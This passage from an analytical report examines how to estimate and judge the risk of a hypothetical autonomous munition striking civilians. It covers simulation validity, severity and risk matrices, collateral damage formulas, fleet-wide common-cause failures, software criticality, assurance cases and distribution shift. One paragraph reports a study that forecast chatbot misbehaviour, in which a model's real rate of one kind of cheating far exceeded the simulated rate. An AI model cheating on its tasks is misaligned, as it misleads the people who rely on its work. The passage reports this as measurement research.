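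Variability is especially important for rare events. Suppose the scores for ambulances follow a bell curve with an average of 30, and the munition attacks anything that scores 55 or more. If the standard deviation is 5, as in the simulation, the munition attacks about 1 ambulance in 3.5 million. If it is actually 6, the munition attacks about 1 in 65,000, or more than 50 times as many. With 30 live flights, a standard statistical test would miss that difference more than half the time. Testers could therefore find that the simulation matches live flights well in ordinary encounters and still badly misestimate how often rare ones happen.

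Researchers who simulate traffic have faced the same problem. For their 2021 paper, Feng and colleagues built a simulator from recordings of real drivers, then simulated about 20,000 kilometres and compared speeds and the gaps between vehicles with the recordings. The distributions were very similar, but the recordings covered only motorways in dry weather and daylight. The comparison also covered ordinary driving, so it does not establish that the simulator reproduces crashes accurately.

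*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a later simulator that also reproduces the real rates, types and severities of crashes in city traffic. Its developers believe it was the first to represent real driving statistically, but caution that people may drive differently around a driverless car. The developers could make this stronger comparison with reality because crashes are recorded, whereas an army has no similar record of encounters for a munition it has never used.

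Few studies have directly compared simulated and real rates of behaviour for learned systems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did so at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an earlier chatbot, had a new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same graders on its real conversations.

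The simulated and real rates were generally within a factor of two to five of each other. The worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how the model's software tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

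Overall, the forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Williams and colleagues also had the advantage of starting from real conversations, while the munition's engineers would have to generate most of their scenes. If the munition's simulator were wrong by the same factor of 21, a simulated rate of 1 attack per 100,000 ambulances could mean a real rate of about 1 in 4,800.

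## Severity: how much harm a behaviour does

Severity is the amount of harm a behaviour does if it occurs. It is separate from probability, since a strike on a full bus kills as many people whether it happens once in a thousand encounters or once in a million. It also doesn't depend on intent, because a mistaken strike does the same damage as a deliberate one. Severity doesn't show whether a strike was lawful either. An attack on a military headquarters can be lawful even if it kills civilians nearby, and deliberately firing at a civilian bus is unlawful even if the warhead fails to explode.

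### Four categories designed for accidents

American weapons programmes usually classify severity with the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It has four categories, and an outcome falls into the most serious one for which it meets any of the thresholds:

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
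| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

As the lost work days suggest, these categories suit accidents such as a rocket motor igniting in storage, but they are less useful for a weapon that attacks the wrong thing. The top category has no upper limit, so a strike that kills one farmer, a strike that kills 24 bus passengers, and the loss of an empty friendly radar worth $12 million all get the same rating. The lowest category, negligible, includes the destruction of an unoccupied $50,000 tractor, although a family may depend on it for income.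 The table also leaves out the harm done by a tank that the munition failed to attack.

*Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes that the Pentagon made to the standard in September 2023. The list includes no change to the severity categories. It does include a definition of civilian harm, which covers deaths, injuries, damage to civilian property and, where practicable, wider effects such as the loss of services that civilians depend on. Engineers must now identify requirements for limiting civilian harm along with a system's other requirements. A 2024 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a revision. A safety supplement from the U.S. Air Force (2026) still refers to the existing version.

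Escalation is even harder to fit into the categories. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an armed autonomous drone patrolling a disputed area during a crisis. The drone might correctly identify an enemy target and attack it when no commander wanted to start fighting. The strike might kill two soldiers, but the harm would include whatever the enemy did in response, which nobody can predict from a table of weapon effects.

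An army could deal with some of these problems by splitting the top category into levels by number of deaths, and by separately recording civilian deaths, friendly deaths and the danger of escalation. It would still need a way to predict how many people a strike would hurt.

### Predicting the harm from one strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes how American analysts estimate harm to civilians near a target. A classified version has since replaced it, so the details may have changed. Specialists first use data on each warhead's blast, fragments and debris to calculate a collateral effects radius, the distance within which the danger to people or buildings exceeds a set threshold.

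The radius also allows for the weapon missing its target. Suppose 90% of munitions land within 3 metres of their aim point, and 90% of target positions are accurate to within 4 metres. The method combines the two errors as √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres. If fragments were dangerous out to 35 metres, adding this error would give a radius of 40 metres.

Analysts then draw the radius around the target and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, they rate the expected collateral damage as low and stop. Otherwise they move to the next of five levels:

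| Level | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that the target has been identified and is valid, then applies one large radius that covers nearly every non-nuclear weapon |
| 2 | Assumes a precision-guided weapon, without choosing a warhead |
| 3 | Chooses a particular warhead and fuze |
| 4 | Assumes that civilians are indoors, and uses a radius based on damage to buildings |
| 5 | Estimates the number of civilian casualties |

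Some targets go to level 5 whatever is around them, including buildings that serve both civilian and military purposes.

People can still be hurt when a behaviour has a low rating. At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance that a standing, unprotected person suffers a serious wound. If ten people stood just outside the radius, each with a chance of nearly 10%, the chance of at least one serious wound could be as high as 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The published radii are rounded up, so the real danger is somewhat lower. At level 4, the threshold is 1% structural damage from blast.

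The choice of fuze affects who is in danger. A warhead that explodes underground throws out fewer fragments, but it also throws debris from the crater. One that explodes in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people outdoors.

At level 5, analysts estimate casualties for each affected building or outdoor area:

casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

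The number of people comes from regional tables, which list typical densities for homes, schools, shops and other places by day, at night and during special events. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For a building, it is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if it is only in the outer half.

Suppose half of a 6,000-square-foot school is inside the radius, and the table gives 20 people per 1,000 square feet by day and none at night. The daytime estimate is 3 × 20 × 1, or 60 casualties, if the school reaches the inner half of the radius, and 3 × 20 × 0.25, or 15, if it reaches only the outer half. The formula is rough, because moving the aim point by a metre could change the estimate by a factor of four. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count.

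Commanders used to compare the estimate with a set limit on expected civilian casualties. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reports that the Pentagon removed this limit from its doctrine in 2018.

### Applying the procedure to the munition

The procedure for estimating collateral damage starts with an identified target in a known place, but the operator of a munition that searches for its own target knows only the search area. Scharre points out that the operator of the Harpy, a munition that hunts radars, can judge the likely collateral damage only for the area in general.

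The rules for moving targets offer a partial solution. Analysts may draw the radius around buildings along the target's route instead of around the target itself. Engineers could load these circles into the munition's map as places where it must not attack. This would help protect houses and schools, but the map could not show a family walking along the road.

The Joint Chiefs' procedure does not cover pedestrians and passing cars whose presence analysts cannot predict, or secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank catching fire. It also assumes that the weapon works as designed. These exclusions are understandable in a method that analysts must apply quickly, but they matter a great deal when engineers estimate the harm an autonomous weapon could do. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs say that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If the munition mistakes a bus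 for a troop carrier, an estimate of the harm around a troop carrier will not include the bus passengers. The engineers need a separate estimate for each kind of object that the munition might attack by mistake.

There is little public evidence of how accurate the estimates are, even for ordinary strikes. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018) says the formal procedure "has never been calibrated with real world data". Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the article, had also worked on a 2010 Joint Staff study that called for comparing estimates with real-world data. The article says this comparison could show that some estimates are too high and others too low, and that commanders would gain freedom of action where they were too high.

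The Pentagon says the procedure is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. But in early 2021 Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon had released no information on how well its main software tool for these estimates helps reduce civilian casualties. Asked about the tool's effectiveness, Lewis said "we don't really have an answer".

Comparing estimates with results would help only if the army counted the results accurately. Just Security's *Legal Implications of the Defect in Pentagon’s Civilian Casualty Assessments* points out that if investigators miss deaths after a strike, planners who learn from their reports will probably expect too few deaths next time. An estimation procedure could then appear accurate because its estimates and the counts were both too low.

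### The average and the worst credible case

The same behaviour can cause very different amounts of harm, so a single number is a poor description of severity. The table gives invented figures for what happens when the munition wrongly strikes a civilian vehicle:

| Vehicle struck | Share of wrong strikes | Deaths | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vehicle | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Tractor or lorry with a driver | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
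| Family car | 9% | 4 | 0.36 |
| Full bus | 1% | 24 | 0.24 |
| All wrong strikes | 100% | | 1.00 |

A wrong strike kills one person on average, but half kill nobody and one in 100 kills 24 people. A planner can use the average to calculate the expected number of deaths over a long campaign, but it is much less helpful to an official deciding whether the army could accept the worst single strike.

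For that decision, safety engineers often use the worst credible case, meaning the worst outcome they think could realistically happen. In the table, it is the bus. A strike on a fuel lorry in a crowded market could kill more than 100 people, but the engineers might leave it out as too unlikely. The severity estimate then depends partly on a judgement about probability, so they should write down how unlikely an outcome had to be for them to exclude it.

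They also need to match each outcome with its own probability. If the munition wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, and 1% of those strikes hit a full bus, it kills 24 people about once in 100,000 encounters with civilian vehicles. Combining the 24 deaths with the 1-in-1,000 rate would exaggerate the danger a hundredfold.

Rare outcomes are easy to miss in past data. Even with records of 100 wrong strikes, there would be a 37% chance that none involved a bus. The average would then appear to be about 0.77 deaths and the worst case four.

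Planners can also wrongly dismiss an outcome. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon blamed explosives that Islamic State had planted there. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The case shows how far the harm can exceed what a planner expects when there are hidden people and a secondary explosion, but it doesn't test the formula, because planners had not made even an informal damage estimate just before the strike.

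### How much damage the weapon can do before somebody stops it

The estimates so far concern a single strike, but a weapon that makes one mistake may make more. Scharre therefore measures the consequences of a failure by a weapon's damage potential, the amount of damage it could do before people correct it or it stops operating. This depends on what the weapon carries and what it attacks, how fast it attacks, how many shots it has, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice the problem and intervene.

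He compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars, and asks what would happen if the software mistook civilian or friendly objects for targets:

- The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. It can hit the wrong object only if one is in its narrow field of view during that time.
- The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It can destroy only one object, but operators may be unable to recall the others already in the air.
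- A hypothetical reusable drone that asks a person to approve each target might make one bad strike before the operator noticed the problem and stopped approving more.
- The same drone without human approval could continue attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon has a higher damage potential than an otherwise equivalent semi-autonomous one. The comparison is fair for the two drones but less clear for the two single-use weapons, the Harpy and the HARM. He says the Harpy has more damage potential because it has more time and space in which to find a wrong target. That makes a wrong strike more likely, but each weapon can still make only one strike, so the difference is partly in probability.

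An autonomous weapon can still be less dangerous than a weapon under human control. The invented munition carries one small warhead, whereas a crewed bomber may carry many large ones. Human control also limits damage only if the operator understands what is happening and reacts in time. Scharre notes that if a machine acts much faster than people can, its damage potential may be high even when someone is supervising it.

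For a single-use munition, much of the danger comes from launching more of them. If an army launches ten munitions an hour, and news that one has hit a bus takes six hours to reach the commander, the army will have launched 60 more by then. Better reporting from the field could reduce the harm even if the software stayed the same.

### One flaw in a hundred copies

Scharre argues that militaries should consider how much damage all the identical weapons in use at one time could do together. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same terrible mistake, but if one copy of a weapon makes a mistake, the others probably will too, because they run the same software. Sparrow and colleagues similarly warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. This is a common-cause failure across a fleet. Soldiers who all receive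 the same false intelligence report can also make the same mistake, so the difference is one of degree.

Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, and each has a 1% chance of making a wrong strike. The expected number of wrong strikes is 100 × 0.01, or one. If the munitions fail independently, the probability of exactly k wrong strikes is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k munitions out of 100. Adding up the results for ten or more gives about 1 in 13 million.

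Now suppose the 1% is instead the chance that the software has a flaw that will make every munition attack a civilian vehicle in this area. The expected number is still one, because there is a 1% chance of 100 wrong strikes. But the chance of ten or more is now 1 in 100, which is about 130,000 times as high. A milder flaw produces a similar result:

| Cause of the wrong strikes | Expected number | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
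|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 37% | 1 in 13 million |
| 2% chance of a flaw that affects each munition half the time | 1 | 98% | 1 in 50 |
| 1% chance of a flaw that affects every munition | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

An army that knows only that each munition has a 1% chance of a wrong strike can't tell which row applies. If the errors are independent, the army would probably see at least one wrong strike on the fleet's first use and could start looking for the cause. It would probably see none if the fleet has a possible shared flaw, and might send more munitions next time.

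Testing more copies of the munition wouldn't help much, because they all contain the same network. Testers would learn more by showing one copy many different vehicles. The army could also use two different networks, each in half of the munitions, so that a flaw in one network would affect at most 50 munitions. But if the networks' developers trained them on the same pictures, both might misidentify the same tractor.

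### Limiting harm when the probability is unknown

An army can limit the total harm without knowing how likely a wrong strike is. It assumes that every munition will attack the wrong thing and calculates

greatest harm = munitions × attacks per munition × most people one attack could kill

Suppose the army launches 20 single-use munitions over farmland where no attack could kill more than five people. The greatest possible harm is 100 deaths (20 munitions × 1 attack each × 5 deaths per attack). If the army launches them four at a time and checks what each group has hit before sending the next, it can stop after the first bad group. For a flaw that affects every munition, this limits the greatest possible harm to 20 deaths, an 80% reduction, but only if somebody can find out what the munitions hit.

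Limiting the search area reduces severity by keeping the munition away from places where one strike could kill many people. Halving the single-use munition's search time roughly halves the number of civilian vehicles it meets, which makes a wrong strike less likely but no less severe. For a reusable drone, a shorter mission can also reduce how many attacks it has time to make.

Scharre says that, other things being equal, a weapon that attacks people is more hazardous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars. Hales reports that the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm calls for safety reviews of future weapons to consider ways to make a weapon safe, abort an attack after launch and adjust the size of the explosion.

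These limits are only as reliable as whatever enforces them. A munition with one warhead can't make two attacks, and one whose battery lasts 30 minutes can't search for three hours. A software boundary is weaker because jamming can defeat it, as in the earlier fault tree. An army that doesn't trust its probability estimate should therefore rely on physical limits where it can.

Automatic checks during flight can enforce some of the other limits. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety monitor with three guards. For the munition, an environmental guard could check for smoke or poor visibility, a health guard could check that the camera and navigation are working, and a behaviour guard could block a dive towards a point outside the marked area. If any guard found a problem, the monitor would start a recovery action, such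 as climbing away or ending the flight over empty ground.

Engineers can write most of these checks as simple rules, which are much easier to verify than a neural network. But no simple rule can distinguish a tractor from a tank, so the monitor would not stop a mistaken attack on a tractor in clear weather inside the marked area. The recovery action can also cause harm, for example if the munition lands with a live warhead that a child later finds. To keep working during jamming, the monitor would need its own way of finding the munition's position, such as a sensor that tracks its movements, though the sensor's error would grow during the flight.

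## Combining probability and severity into a risk decision

An official deciding whether to field the munition has to weigh how often it will do each harmful thing against how much harm each would do. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

If the munition wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets, and each wrong attack kills one person, the expected harm is 0.001 deaths per encounter, or 10 deaths in a campaign with 10,000 civilian vehicles. Officials can add up the expected harm from different behaviours and compare it with the cost of a safeguard. A camera that halved the error rate would save five lives on average in that campaign.

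A different design might never attack ordinary vehicles but, once in 100,000 encounters, dive into a crowded market and kill 100 people. Its expected harm is also 10 deaths per campaign, but it has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing at least 100, whereas the original design will almost certainly kill between 1 and 20 people.

Someone who thinks every death counts equally could treat the two designs alike. But 100 deaths at once might widen the war, and the army would have no smaller accidents to learn from beforehand. The probability of the rarer failure is also harder to check, since 3,000 live encounters would probably reveal the first problem and miss the second.

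### The American risk matrix

American weapons programmes usually look up a risk grade in a table instead of multiplying probability by severity. Under MIL-STD-882E, which defines the four severity categories, engineers find the grade by combining a severity category with a probability level. The matrix below comes from the standard's original text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The numerical ranges are examples from an optional appendix.

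| Probability level | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

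Engineers can also record a hazard as "eliminated", but only if it can no longer occur. Training and warnings are never enough for that.

The grade determines who may accept the risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree to any serious or high risk. The middle tier may have changed, because the Pentagon announced in November 2025 that it was reorganising the programme executive offices under new "portfolio acquisition executives", according to *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026).

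The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E, with the 2023 changes on civilian harm, still seems to be in force. In June 2026 a standards catalogue listed the U.S. Air Force's amended version as the most current. DeLuca and Vega (2024) write in *MIL-STD-882E* that a successor, MIL-STD-882F, would need a working group's recommendation and a senior council's approval. The group had also looked for a non-government standard to use instead. Hales reports that it identified 31, found only one serious candidate, and rejected that one for several reasons, including its lack of a mandatory risk matrix.

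Two of the ways the munition could kill a civilian get the same risk rating, although one is 69 times as likely as the other. Inside the marked area, the munition wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, and half of those attacks kill somebody, so there is one fatal strike per 2,000 encounters. For a farmer driving a tractor just outside the area, the earlier fault tree gave one fatal strike per 138,000 encounters once the engineers allowed for jamming. A death is catastrophic and both probabilities are "remote", so both risks are rated "serious".

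The differences within a cell can be much larger. "Remote" covers a factor of 1,000 in probability, and "catastrophic" has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one farmer is in the same cell as an almost 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 24 bus passengers, though the second risk has nearly 24,000 times the expected deaths.

The risk grade also depends on the unit over which probability is measured. Over a mission with 40 civilian vehicles, the chance of a fatal strike inside the area is about 2%. That counts as "probable" and makes the risk "high", although the weapon and the roads are the same. The Department of Defense lets each programme choose its unit, such as a flight hour, a firing or the life of one item, and requires the programme to document the numbers it uses.

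For a single-use munition, the life of one item is one mission, so a fatal strike is still "probable" by the numerical definition. But the standard's verbal definition of "probable" is that the event will occur several times in the life of an item, which is impossible for a munition with one warhead. An engineer using the verbal definitions would likely choose "remote" ("unlikely, but possible") and report a serious risk instead of a high one.

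### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example that Cox and colleagues based on an older edition of the military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, so the leak with the larger single spill gets the higher grade. But the leak with the smaller spills adds up to about 52 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

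Ten pounds at once may do more damage than the same amount in drips, so total weight may be the wrong measure of harm, but that defence doesn't work for money. Suppose the munition destroys a friendly radar worth $9 million in 1 of every 2,000 missions, an expected loss of $4,500 per mission. In the current matrix this is critical and remote, so the risk is medium and a programme manager can accept it. If it instead destroyed a $12 million radar in 1 of every 500,000 missions, the expected loss would be $24 per mission, but the risk would be serious and need a more senior official's approval.

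Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, summarises Cox's harshest criticism, which is that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random if more frequent risks tend to be less severe. A simple matrix, for example, might score probability and severity from 0 to 1, count anything above 0.5 as high, and grade a risk medium if one score is high and low if neither is.

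| Risk | Probability | Severity | Product | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

An official who dealt with the medium risks first would always leave the worst risk until last, while one who chose at random would do so only a third of the time. Weapons may well have this pattern, because common mistakes usually kill few people and disasters are rare.

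Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations and says they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. But the errors in these examples occur even if an expert places every risk in the correct cell. A better defence of matrices is that they are quick, they get engineers and officials to discuss the same list of hazards, and nobody has precise figures to multiply early in a project. This justifies using a matrix to separate obviously large risks from obviously small ones. Once the engineers have even rough numerical ranges for probability and severity, they can multiply them to see whether the order of two risks is in doubt.

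Numbering the categories can make things worse. Some engineers multiply the numbers, so a probability level of 2 and a severity level of 3 give a score of 6.

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) points out that when a risk score is the probability level multiplied by the severity level, two risks with the same score can differ by a factor of almost 1,000. If each level is ten times the one below it, the level numbers work like exponents, so engineers should add them instead. Levels 1 and 6 have the same product as levels 2 and 3, but the first pair adds up to 7 and the second to 5, so the actual risks differ by a factor of 100.

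The Department of Defense allows programmes to use a tailored matrix with formal approval. An army could divide both probability and number of deaths into tenfold bands. Two risks in the same cell could then differ by at most a factor of 100, compared with 24,000 in the example above.

### Grading software by how much it controls

The standard has a separate procedure for software. The Department of Defense's reason is that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data. Engineers therefore grade each function by how severe an accident it could contribute to and how much control it has over dangerous hardware. The result is a criticality index, where 1 calls for the most checking:

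| Control category | Role of the software | Index if somebody could die |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls the hardware, with no chance for a safe intervention | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or somebody else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
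| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls the hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 |

For index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Code analysis is not mandatory for index 2, and neither code nor design analysis is mandatory for index 3. The munition's recognition software is semi-autonomous while the operator has time to abort and autonomous when the link is down, so it gets index 1 in both cases.

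A reviewer could find no flaws in the code that runs a neural network and still not know whether the network misclassifies tractors as tanks. Green noted in a 2023 briefing that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning.

An optional appendix suggests grading a software defect by counting the independent safeguards that remain. If a defect could lead to a death, the risk is high with no safeguard left, serious with one and medium with two. When the munition misidentifies a tractor outside the marked area, the geographic check and the operator's abort command remain as safeguards, so the risk appears to be medium without jamming. A jammer can defeat both at once, so under jamming the risk should be high.

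### Whether careful work means a low failure rate

If a programme skips any of the tasks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. This is sensible because nobody knows what the missing checks would have found. But completing the tasks doesn't give engineers a failure rate.

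Careful checking probably removes faults, but the number of faults is a poor guide to how often software fails. A program with 50 faults that each need a rare combination of inputs may fail less often than a program with one fault that occurs every time it detects a tractor. To measure how much checking lowers the failure rate, researchers would need field records from systems that were checked to different degrees. Those records would still be hard to interpret, because development programmes check the most dangerous software most thoroughly, and that software may also be the most complex.

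A measured track record of systems built the same way is more informative than rigorous development alone, because it can justify prior confidence in a new system and so shorten its testing. Without such a record, rigour is a reason to expect fewer errors, but it can't support a claimed probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a main claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. For the munition, the main claim might be that it attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles inside its operating envelope. Three supporting claims could be:

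- The munition attacked none of the 2,995 civilian vehicles in the trials.
- Those vehicles and conditions were representative of the ones it will meet in the field.
- Every munition carries the same frozen model that the testers used.

The trial records support only the first of these claims. Traffic counts and weather data might support the second, and a check of the installed software might support the third. Laying out the argument this way helps a reviewer see that a perfect test result proves little if the testers flew only over empty farmland.

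The main weakness is that the people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to look for evidence that supports the claim. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed recently, but an official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the most important dangers, partly because people widely assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for decades must be safe.

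Doubts about the supporting claims also add up. If the main claim needs all three to be true, and each is independently 90% likely to be true, there is only a 73% chance that all three are. An army can reduce the bias by having a separate team look for reasons the main claim is false, though that team can also miss a danger.

### Choosing an acceptable level

None of these methods determines how much risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition specifies who decides but sets no limit on how much risk they can accept.

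One option is to set a fixed limit on the failure rate, as civil aviation does with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testers can plan a trial around a number, and outsiders can check whether the weapon met it. But a fixed limit per encounter with a civilian vehicle allows more deaths where there are more vehicles. An army could instead limit expected deaths per campaign. If it accepted two, and each wrong attack killed one person on average, the munition could wrongly attack at most 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles in a campaign where it encountered 10,000, or 1 in 500 where it encountered 1,000. Choosing two deaths is still a moral and political judgement, and whether the law would allow it is a separate question.

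Another option is to require the weapon to do at least as well as trained people at the same task. This seems fair, since the army would otherwise send people, but very little data exists on how often those people make mistakes. Driverless cars have a human baseline because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Armies investigate some wrongful strikes, but they rarely count the civilian vehicles that soldiers looked at and left alone, so they can't calculate an error rate per encounter.

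An army could collect the data by showing the same simulated encounters to trained crews and to the munition's software. If the crews wrongly attacked 3 in 1,000 civilian vehicles and the munition 1 in 1,000, the army would need about 7,800 encounters for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. At 20 encounters an hour, that is 390 hours of crew time. The crews would also know that nobody was shooting at them, so their error rate in combat might be quite different.

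A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths either. If the munition makes a third as many errors per encounter as the crews, but the army uses it in four times as many encounters, it will attack a third more civilian vehicles than they would have.

Other researchers have designed scoring schemes for governments negotiating international rules. *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2015), a working paper from a Berlin research institute, scores a weapon on 15 characteristics in five groups: physical characteristics, armament, human involvement, information processing and exposure. A formula converts the scores into a percentage of the maximum, and the paper tentatively suggests that any weapon at 50% or more needs a closer look.

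The researchers scored 11 systems, often using estimates because the details were secret. The only three to reach 50% were a projected stealthy combat drone, an imaginary robot insect and a swarm of those insects, none of which was in service. The researchers took this as a sign that the threshold was plausible, because it fitted the common view that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but that reasoning is rather circular. The Harpy scored below 50%, although it searches for radars and attacks them without an operator choosing each one.

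Dickow and colleagues use "risk" mainly to mean a combination of how little control people retain and how militarily powerful the weapon is. Their score therefore can't replace an estimate of how often the munition attacks civilian vehicles. It is closer to the software control categories, and could help governments decide which weapons to examine most carefully.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a scheme from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They divide risk into hazard (such as the munition's warhead and autonomy), exposure (who and what is within reach), vulnerability (for example, people who can't leave the area) and response (such as abort commands or outside audits). They also consider how these factors interact, and add wider risks, such as political pressure to field a weapon before testing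 is finished.

Assessors then place the weapon in a matrix with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. Blanchard and colleagues know that matrices have been criticised but consider them effective when refined. However, their illustration is very coarse. The lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, so the munition would be in the same band whether it wrongly attacked 1 in 10 civilian vehicles or 1 in 100,000. A "serious" harm with a likelihood of 15% would count as negligible. They describe the matrix as a starting point, and an army would need much narrower likelihood bands at the low end.

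Their treatment of weak evidence is more useful. Assessors rate the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak, based on the data, the assumptions, how well they understand the system and whether experts agree. A low probability with weak support can then get the same grade as a higher one with strong support. For example, if the munition's error rate came only from an unchecked simulator, it would get a worse grade than the same rate from live trials.

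To decide what is tolerable, Blanchard and colleagues suggest a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

weight = (interference × value of the principle) / (importance × value of the military interest)

Interference is how much the weapon threatens a principle, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants. Importance is how much the military interest matters in the particular case. The two values are the general worth the community gives to the principle and to the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle. If the general values are equal, a government that scores interference at 4 and importance at 2 gets a result of 2, while a government that reverses the scores gets 0.5 for the same weapon. Blanchard and colleagues assign no numbers because countries have not agreed on any. They want a forum of affected groups, including armed forces, civilians and humanitarian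 organisations, to decide how much risk is tolerable, but acknowledge that the international community it would represent is hard to define.

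## Why test results for learned components may not hold in the field

A frozen model gives the same output for the same picture in a war as it did in the trials, but its error rate can change because it receives different pictures. A difference between the situations in training or testing and those in the field is called a distribution shift. Testers can correct for some shifts with arithmetic, but only if they measured the munition's error rate in every situation that occurs in the field.

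### Familiar situations in a new mix

Suppose the munition wrongly engages 0.05% of the civilian vehicles it meets in open country and 1% of those in towns. In the trials, 95% of encounters took place in open country. The war then moves into a built-up region, where only 40% do. The testers can reuse the weighted sum that combines the rates in different situations:

test mix: 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0975%, or about 0.1%

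field mix: 0.40 × 0.05% + 0.60 × 1% = 0.62%

The munition makes six times as many errors per encounter, and the army can work this out without a single new flight.

The new figure is less certain than the old one because it depends mostly on the small number of test encounters in towns. If the trials included 1,000 of these and the munition made ten errors, the true error rate in towns could reasonably be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which would put the field rate between about 0.3% and 1.1%. Testers who think the fighting might reach a town should therefore fly more encounters there than the expected mix includes.

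Reweighting also assumes that the error rate within each situation is the same in the field as in the trials. The "towns" in the trials may have been a mock village with a dozen parked cars. The 1% error rate measured there may not apply to a real town with market stalls and rubble, even though both are classed as towns.

### Situations that the tests left out

If nobody has tested the munition in snow, the testers have no rate for snow to use in calculating the overall rate. Suppose 10% of encounters take place in snow and the rate in the others still averages 0.62%. The overall rate is somewhere between 0.56%, if the munition never attacks a civilian vehicle in snow, and 10.6%, if it always does. Only tests in snow, or a good argument that snow makes no difference, can narrow that range.

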